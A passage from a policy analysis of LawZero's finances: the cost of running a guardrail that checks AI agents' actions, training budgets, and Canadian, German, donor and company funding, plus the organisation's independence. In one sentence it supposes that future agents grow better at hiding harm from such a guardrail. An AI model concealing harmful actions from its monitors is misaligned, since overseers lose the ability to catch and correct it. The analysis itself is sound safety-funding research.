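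A finished guardrail also costs money every time it checks an action. In the earlier example, a guardrail with 100 billion parameters reads 5,000 tokens and uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per check. If the chip runs at 10 per cent of its peak speed, a check takes about ten seconds of chip time and costs just over half a US cent. A million checks a day would cost about US$2 million a year.

The slower mode, which averages over several explanations, is much more expensive. With twenty explanations, each check would cost about 11 cents, and a year of checks would cost US$41 million. LawZero's US$108 million for compute would cover less than three years of checks and leave nothing for research. A bank might pay 11 cents to check a large transfer, but probably not to check each of the thousands of files an agent opens in a day. It makes sense to use the quick mode for most actions and the slow mode for the few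 that could do serious damage.

Running a guardrail costs much more at the scale of a leading company. A guardrail the same size as the agent, reading everything the agent reads, could roughly double the cost of running the agent. One that needed a tenth of the compute would add about 10 per cent. Ten per cent of what OpenAI spent on running its models in 2024 is US$180 million, most of the value of the C$300 million. LawZero could not provide this for free, so the AI companies or their customers would have to pay.

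Prices should fall quickly, though. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of those rates, within a year the US$41 million service would cost under US$5 million. This would help less if the guardrail's task gets harder because the agents keep getting better at hiding harm.

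### How fast the frontier moves

The example in the previous section assumed that the compute used in the largest training runs doubles every year. Epoch AI reports that it grows fivefold. At that rate, a guardrail that needs a tenth of the agent's compute would, in about 17 months rather than three years, need as much compute as today's agent. Cheaper chips offset only part of this growth. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, so the compute that a fixed budget buys falls behind that of the largest training runs by a factor of about 3.4 every year.

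Progress may also be speeding up for reasons other than compute. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the top score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. AI companies also use AI in their own research. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling roughly every month. LawZero can use AI assistants too, but only after companies release them, and it has far less compute to test the ideas they produce.

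So LawZero gains little by saving its money for one large training run later. It would do better to spend early on questions whose answers don't depend on model size, such as whether contextualised training makes a model more honest.

### What each budget could reach

The launch budget was enough for a research demonstration. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens costs about US$270,000 at these prices, so US$15 million would pay for more than 50 such models, or for a few dozen and some retraining of larger open-weight models. The same money could also have paid for a prototype guardrail, but hardly for the testing and customer support that a bank or hospital would expect.

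With C$300 million, LawZero could realistically build a usable guardrail if it starts from an open-weight model. The extra training would take a small part of the compute money, and most of the rest could pay for experiments, attacks by test agents and running the guardrail for the first customers. LawZero could also train a Scientist AI from scratch with 0.5–1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the compute used for Apertus or the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o. Better methods should make it more capable than a 2024 model trained with the same compute, but it is much less certain that it could judge the agents of 2027. The formal safety argument might apply only to the model trained from scratch.

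Neither budget would pay for a model equal to the frontier. On Epoch AI's trend, the final training run alone would have cost about US$1.7 billion in mid-2026 and would cost about US$6 billion in mid-2027. If final runs again made up 10–23 per cent of compute spending on research and development, the mid-2026 model would have needed US$8–18 billion in all. LawZero could spend less if its small experiments carried over well to larger models, but it would still have to pay for the final run, which in mid-2026 would have cost about eight times the C$300 million.

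## Where more money and compute could come from

LawZero could get the money it still lacks from governments, donors or companies. Governments have offered by far the most to date. At an exchange rate of 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, the September 2026 commitment makes up about 86 per cent of the cash LawZero has raised or can expect.

### Canada and Germany

Canada and Germany first jointly mentioned LawZero on 14 February 2026, when their ministers signed a declaration on AI in Munich. The declaration listed LawZero's work as "a potential area for future cooperation", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Five days later, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that the federal government had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. Hemmadi reported that LawZero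 could not yet say how much money it wanted. The Globe and Mail reported that more than $100 million was under discussion, and quoted LawZero as saying that "the vast majority" of its spending was for compute.

Canada and Germany announced the sum on 16 September at the ALL IN conference in Montréal, and LawZero's press release described it as a commitment of "up to" C$300 million. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* on the Canadian news site BetaKit, wrote that LawZero had "secured" C$300 million, which is a stronger claim because "up to" sets only a ceiling. Governments often word grants this way because they pay only for approved costs. The headline of the German version, which LawZero (2026) published a day later, gave the sum in US dollars instead, and US$300 million would be about C$417 million.

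Germany will pay half, according to AFP's *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben* (2026). That leaves C$150 million for Ottawa, in line with the figure the Globe and Mail reported in February. AFP also reported that the German digital ministry said its money would support research and development at LawZero's new German site, which is a condition or close to one. LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin.

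Neither AFP nor Riehl says over what period the money would be paid, and it is unclear whether LawZero has received any of it. On 3 November, Solomon and German digital minister Karsten Wildberger were still discussing how to build on the "recent announcements" to invest in LawZero, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026).

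Ottawa offered the Toronto AI company Cohere up to C$240 million in December 2024 and finalised the investment the following March (Government of Canada, 2025). If LawZero's federal agreement takes as long, it will be ready around the end of 2026. At the rate of spending Bengio expected, LawZero's donations would run out by about March 2027, but they could run out sooner because its staff has more than doubled since the launch.

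Ottawa's C$240 million for Cohere covered only a third of a C$725 million project. According to the Government of Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024), the money was meant to help Cohere attract enough private capital for its partners to build a data centre worth billions. LawZero has no shares to sell, so C$150 million from Ottawa will not bring in investors in the same way. The closest thing it has to matching money is Germany's half.

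### Staff against compute

LawZero's hiring plans affect how much of the C$300 million is left for compute. In February 2026, the Globe and Mail reported that LawZero had about 30 staff and wanted more than 100 within a year. That week, Hemmadi reported, Solomon said the fundraising campaign was meant to bring LawZero to over 200 staff. In July, Ramadori told Patriquin the target was 100 within a year and well over 300 eventually.

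These figures are probably stages of one plan, in which LawZero would grow first to 100 people and then to 200, the size it was raising money for. The 100-person target seems to have been delayed by about five months, since it was still a year away in July. LawZero added only about two people a month between February and July, and it would need to add five a month to reach 100 by July 2027.

The table shows what would be left of the C$300 million after salaries, using the earlier assumption of C$250,000 a year for each employee.

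| Staff | Left after three years of salaries | Left after five years of salaries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | C$225 million | C$175 million |
| 200 | C$150 million | C$50 million |
| 300 | C$75 million | C$75 million short |

This is a little pessimistic, because LawZero would hire people gradually. Even so, compute could take "the vast majority" of the money only if LawZero stayed near 100 people and spent the whole sum in about three years. If the governments spread their payments over five years and LawZero grew to 200 people, it would have about US$36 million for compute over those five years. The payment period could therefore matter as much as the total sum.

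Germany's condition could also limit the size of LawZero's training runs. If the German half can pay only for work in Germany, LawZero has two budgets of C$150 million rather than one of C$300 million. Researchers can work in two cities, but a large training run normally needs its chips in one place. If LawZero spent half of each budget on compute, the largest run either budget could fund would use about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half of what a combined budget would allow. The governments could avoid this by letting LawZero pool the compute money or rent chips in Canada with German money.

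### Public supercomputers

LawZero might also get computing time from public programmes. Ottawa's C$2 billion AI compute strategy includes C$705 million for public research infrastructure and a C$300 million AI Compute Access Fund (separate from LawZero's C$300 million). According to BetaKit's *Canadian government opens $300-million AI Compute Access Fund in latest AI commitment*, the fund pays each successful applicant between C$100,000 and C$5 million. It covers two-thirds of the cost of Canadian cloud computing, or half the cost of foreign services.

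If LawZero qualified for the maximum, it could add C$2.5 million of its own and buy C$7.5 million of compute in Canada. At the prices used earlier, that is about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice what Ai2 needed to train its largest Olmo 3 model. That is enough for many small experiments, but about a thousandth of the compute for a frontier run in mid-2026.

Europe may also be able to help. McLauchlan (2026) reported at the end of October, in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, that Canada is to join the European supercomputer programme. The agreement gives Canadian researchers and start-ups access to Jupiter in Germany and other machines that the EU helped pay for (Loupia, 2026, *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*). LawZero looks like a natural applicant because it has its headquarters in Montréal and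 an office in Berlin.

Jupiter has about 24,000 NVIDIA chips of the same generation as the H100. A tenth of the machine for one month would give LawZero about 1.75 million chip-hours, worth US$3.5 million at US$2 per chip-hour. Even the whole machine for a year would provide only about 210 million chip-hours, fewer than the 246 million used to train Grok 4. Loupia says that Europe and Canada together still do not match the giant data centres in the United States.

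Public supercomputing centers usually allocate time in fixed blocks, through competitions between research proposals. That suits LawZero's planned comparisons of small models, which have a clear beginning and end, but not a guardrail that has to check a bank's transactions continuously.

None of these programmes is large enough to pay for a frontier training run. Canada's entire C$2 billion strategy is worth US$1.44 billion, less than the estimated US$1.7 billion for one such run in mid-2026. At ALL IN, Solomon said no country could take on a project like LawZero's alone, AFP reported. He is clearly right about the full-scale model, at least for countries of Canada's size. Several governments would each have to give many times what Canada and Germany have promised.

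### Donors

The Gates Foundation's August 2025 grant is the main known gift since LawZero's launch. LawZero did not disclose the amount, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, but the rise in its total funding suggests about US$5 million, or less if others also gave in those months. The grant was for new benchmarks and algorithms, so LawZero may not be free to spend it on whatever it needs most.

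Other large gifts in the field suggest a ceiling in the tens of millions of dollars. FAR.AI, another AI safety nonprofit, raised US$30 million, and the German investor Jan Beckers pledged €50 million. LawZero would need 57 times what FAR.AI raised to pay for one frontier training run. A billionaire could give far more than these donors, but it would be unwise to plan on that.

Funders can also give less than they pledge. OpenAI's first backers announced US$1 billion in commitments, but OpenAI says it received about US$130 million in donations. The shortfall helps explain why it turned to investors. It is also a good reason not to count pledges to LawZero, from donors or governments, as money already received.

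Donors have some advantages over governments. They can move quickly. LawZero announced the Gates grant less than three months after its launch, while the Canadian government took seven months to go from a letter of intent to an announced sum. Donors' money may come without conditions on where LawZero works, and it could fund work that a government might not want to support, such as research criticising that government's own use of AI. A US$10 million gift would pay for little of a frontier-scale training run, but it could cover a year's salaries for more than 50 people if a government paid late.

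### Chipmakers, data centres and AI companies

LawZero gave no size, duration or conditions when it announced NVIDIA's donation of computing resources in July 2026. Ramadori said it would be "instrumental in advancing the fundamental science" of Scientist AI, but people tend to speak generously when thanking donors. At US$2 an hour, a hundred H100 chips for a year would be worth about US$1.8 million, enough to pay for a handful of small models. A thousand would be worth about US$18 million, more than the US$15 million set aside for compute from the whole launch budget in the earlier table.

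LawZero can use donated chips immediately, without waiting for a data centre. But NVIDIA could decline to renew the donation when it ends, so it would be risky for LawZero to offer customers a guardrail that runs on those chips.

Riehl says LawZero will use the government funding to set up its partnership with the Canadian data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C, so the partnership is mainly a way of spending the C$300 million rather than another contribution. It will give LawZero dedicated infrastructure in Canada, though according to Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, only part of LawZero's computing infrastructure will be there. That would fit with Germany wanting some of the work done on its own soil, but Fortin does not say where the rest will be.

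Neither Riehl nor Fortin gives a capacity or an opening date. A rough guess at the capacity, based on the budget, is about 2,000 H100 chips, which LawZero could run around the clock for three years if it spent US$108 million on compute. With dedicated chips, LawZero would not have to wait in a queue, which matters for a team that runs many experiments, but it would probably have to pay for the chips even when they were idle.

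An AI company could provide far more than any of these. US$1.7 billion would cover about 16 days of Anthropic's compute spending at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. AI companies also have things that LawZero cannot buy from a data centre, including their most capable agents, which LawZero would need to test a guardrail realistically. If Bengio's small models give good results, one of these companies could pay for a full-scale Scientist AI without straining its budget.

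A company that sells AI agents would be the most awkward funder for LawZero. Suppose such a company pays for the guardrail, and LawZero then finds that the guardrail should block a fifth of what the company's best-selling agent does. The company would want a higher threshold for blocking, and LawZero would know that its next budget depended on its answer. Auditors have a similar problem, since the companies they inspect pay their fees. LawZero could reduce the pressure by taking money from several competing companies and insisting on the right to publish its test results.

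### Whether LawZero can stay independent

Riehl reported the C$300 million in the same article that repeated LawZero's claim to be insulated from government pressures. As a nonprofit, LawZero has no shareholders who can demand a profit, and nobody can buy it. It is still exposed to any funder that threatens to stop paying, and two governments now provide most of its money.

These governments want technological independence and economic benefit as well as safety research. Solomon said the investment would ensure that the next generation of AI is built "safely, responsibly, and on Canadian terms". The February declaration was part of an effort to reduce both countries' dependence on foreign technology, and the Government of Canada described the alliance behind it as a way of "delivering real capability and shared economic benefit". For now, these aims mostly match LawZero's. A government worried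 about relying on American AI has a good reason to pay for an alternative, and Wildberger presented Scientist AI as an alternative to autonomous agents that might be uncontrollable.

LawZero's interests could conflict with those of its government funders over Cohere. According to the Government of Canada, the ministers in Berlin discussed their support for LawZero together with their support for Cohere, which has merged with the German company Aleph Alpha. If LawZero tested Cohere's agents and found them dangerous, both of its main funders would have an interest in a mild report. LawZero's managers could notice this without either government saying anything. A written guarantee that LawZero may publish its findings about any company would help, and it would be easiest to get before the final agreements are signed.

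Having two government funders is safer than having one, because LawZero could refuse an unreasonable demand from Canada and still have Germany's half of the funding. This fits Bengio's own idea of independence, in which no single government decides alone, better than the word "insulated" does. But Canada and Germany are close allies with a joint AI policy, so they might well make the same demand.

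NVIDIA sells chips to the companies whose agents LawZero wants to check, and it could lose sales if a guardrail slowed the adoption of AI. But it has less influence over LawZero, which would probably use NVIDIA chips even if it had to rent them and could replace a modest donation with cash. Hypertec and 5C are suppliers, so if anything LawZero has influence over them.

It would be up to LawZero's directors to refuse an unreasonable demand. LawZero named its first board in January 2026, with Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation, as chair. The other members are Bengio; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; Valérie Pisano, chief executive of Mila; and John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce. None of them represents a government or NVIDIA on the board. Most have careers and reputations that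 do not depend on LawZero, which should make it easier to refuse. Pisano is in a harder position because Mila also receives money from the Canadian government.

The board can turn down money only if LawZero can survive without it. A reserve of C$10 million would pay 40 staff for a year while the board looked for another funder. Paying 200 staff for a year would take C$50 million, slightly more than all the donations LawZero had raised by August 2025.
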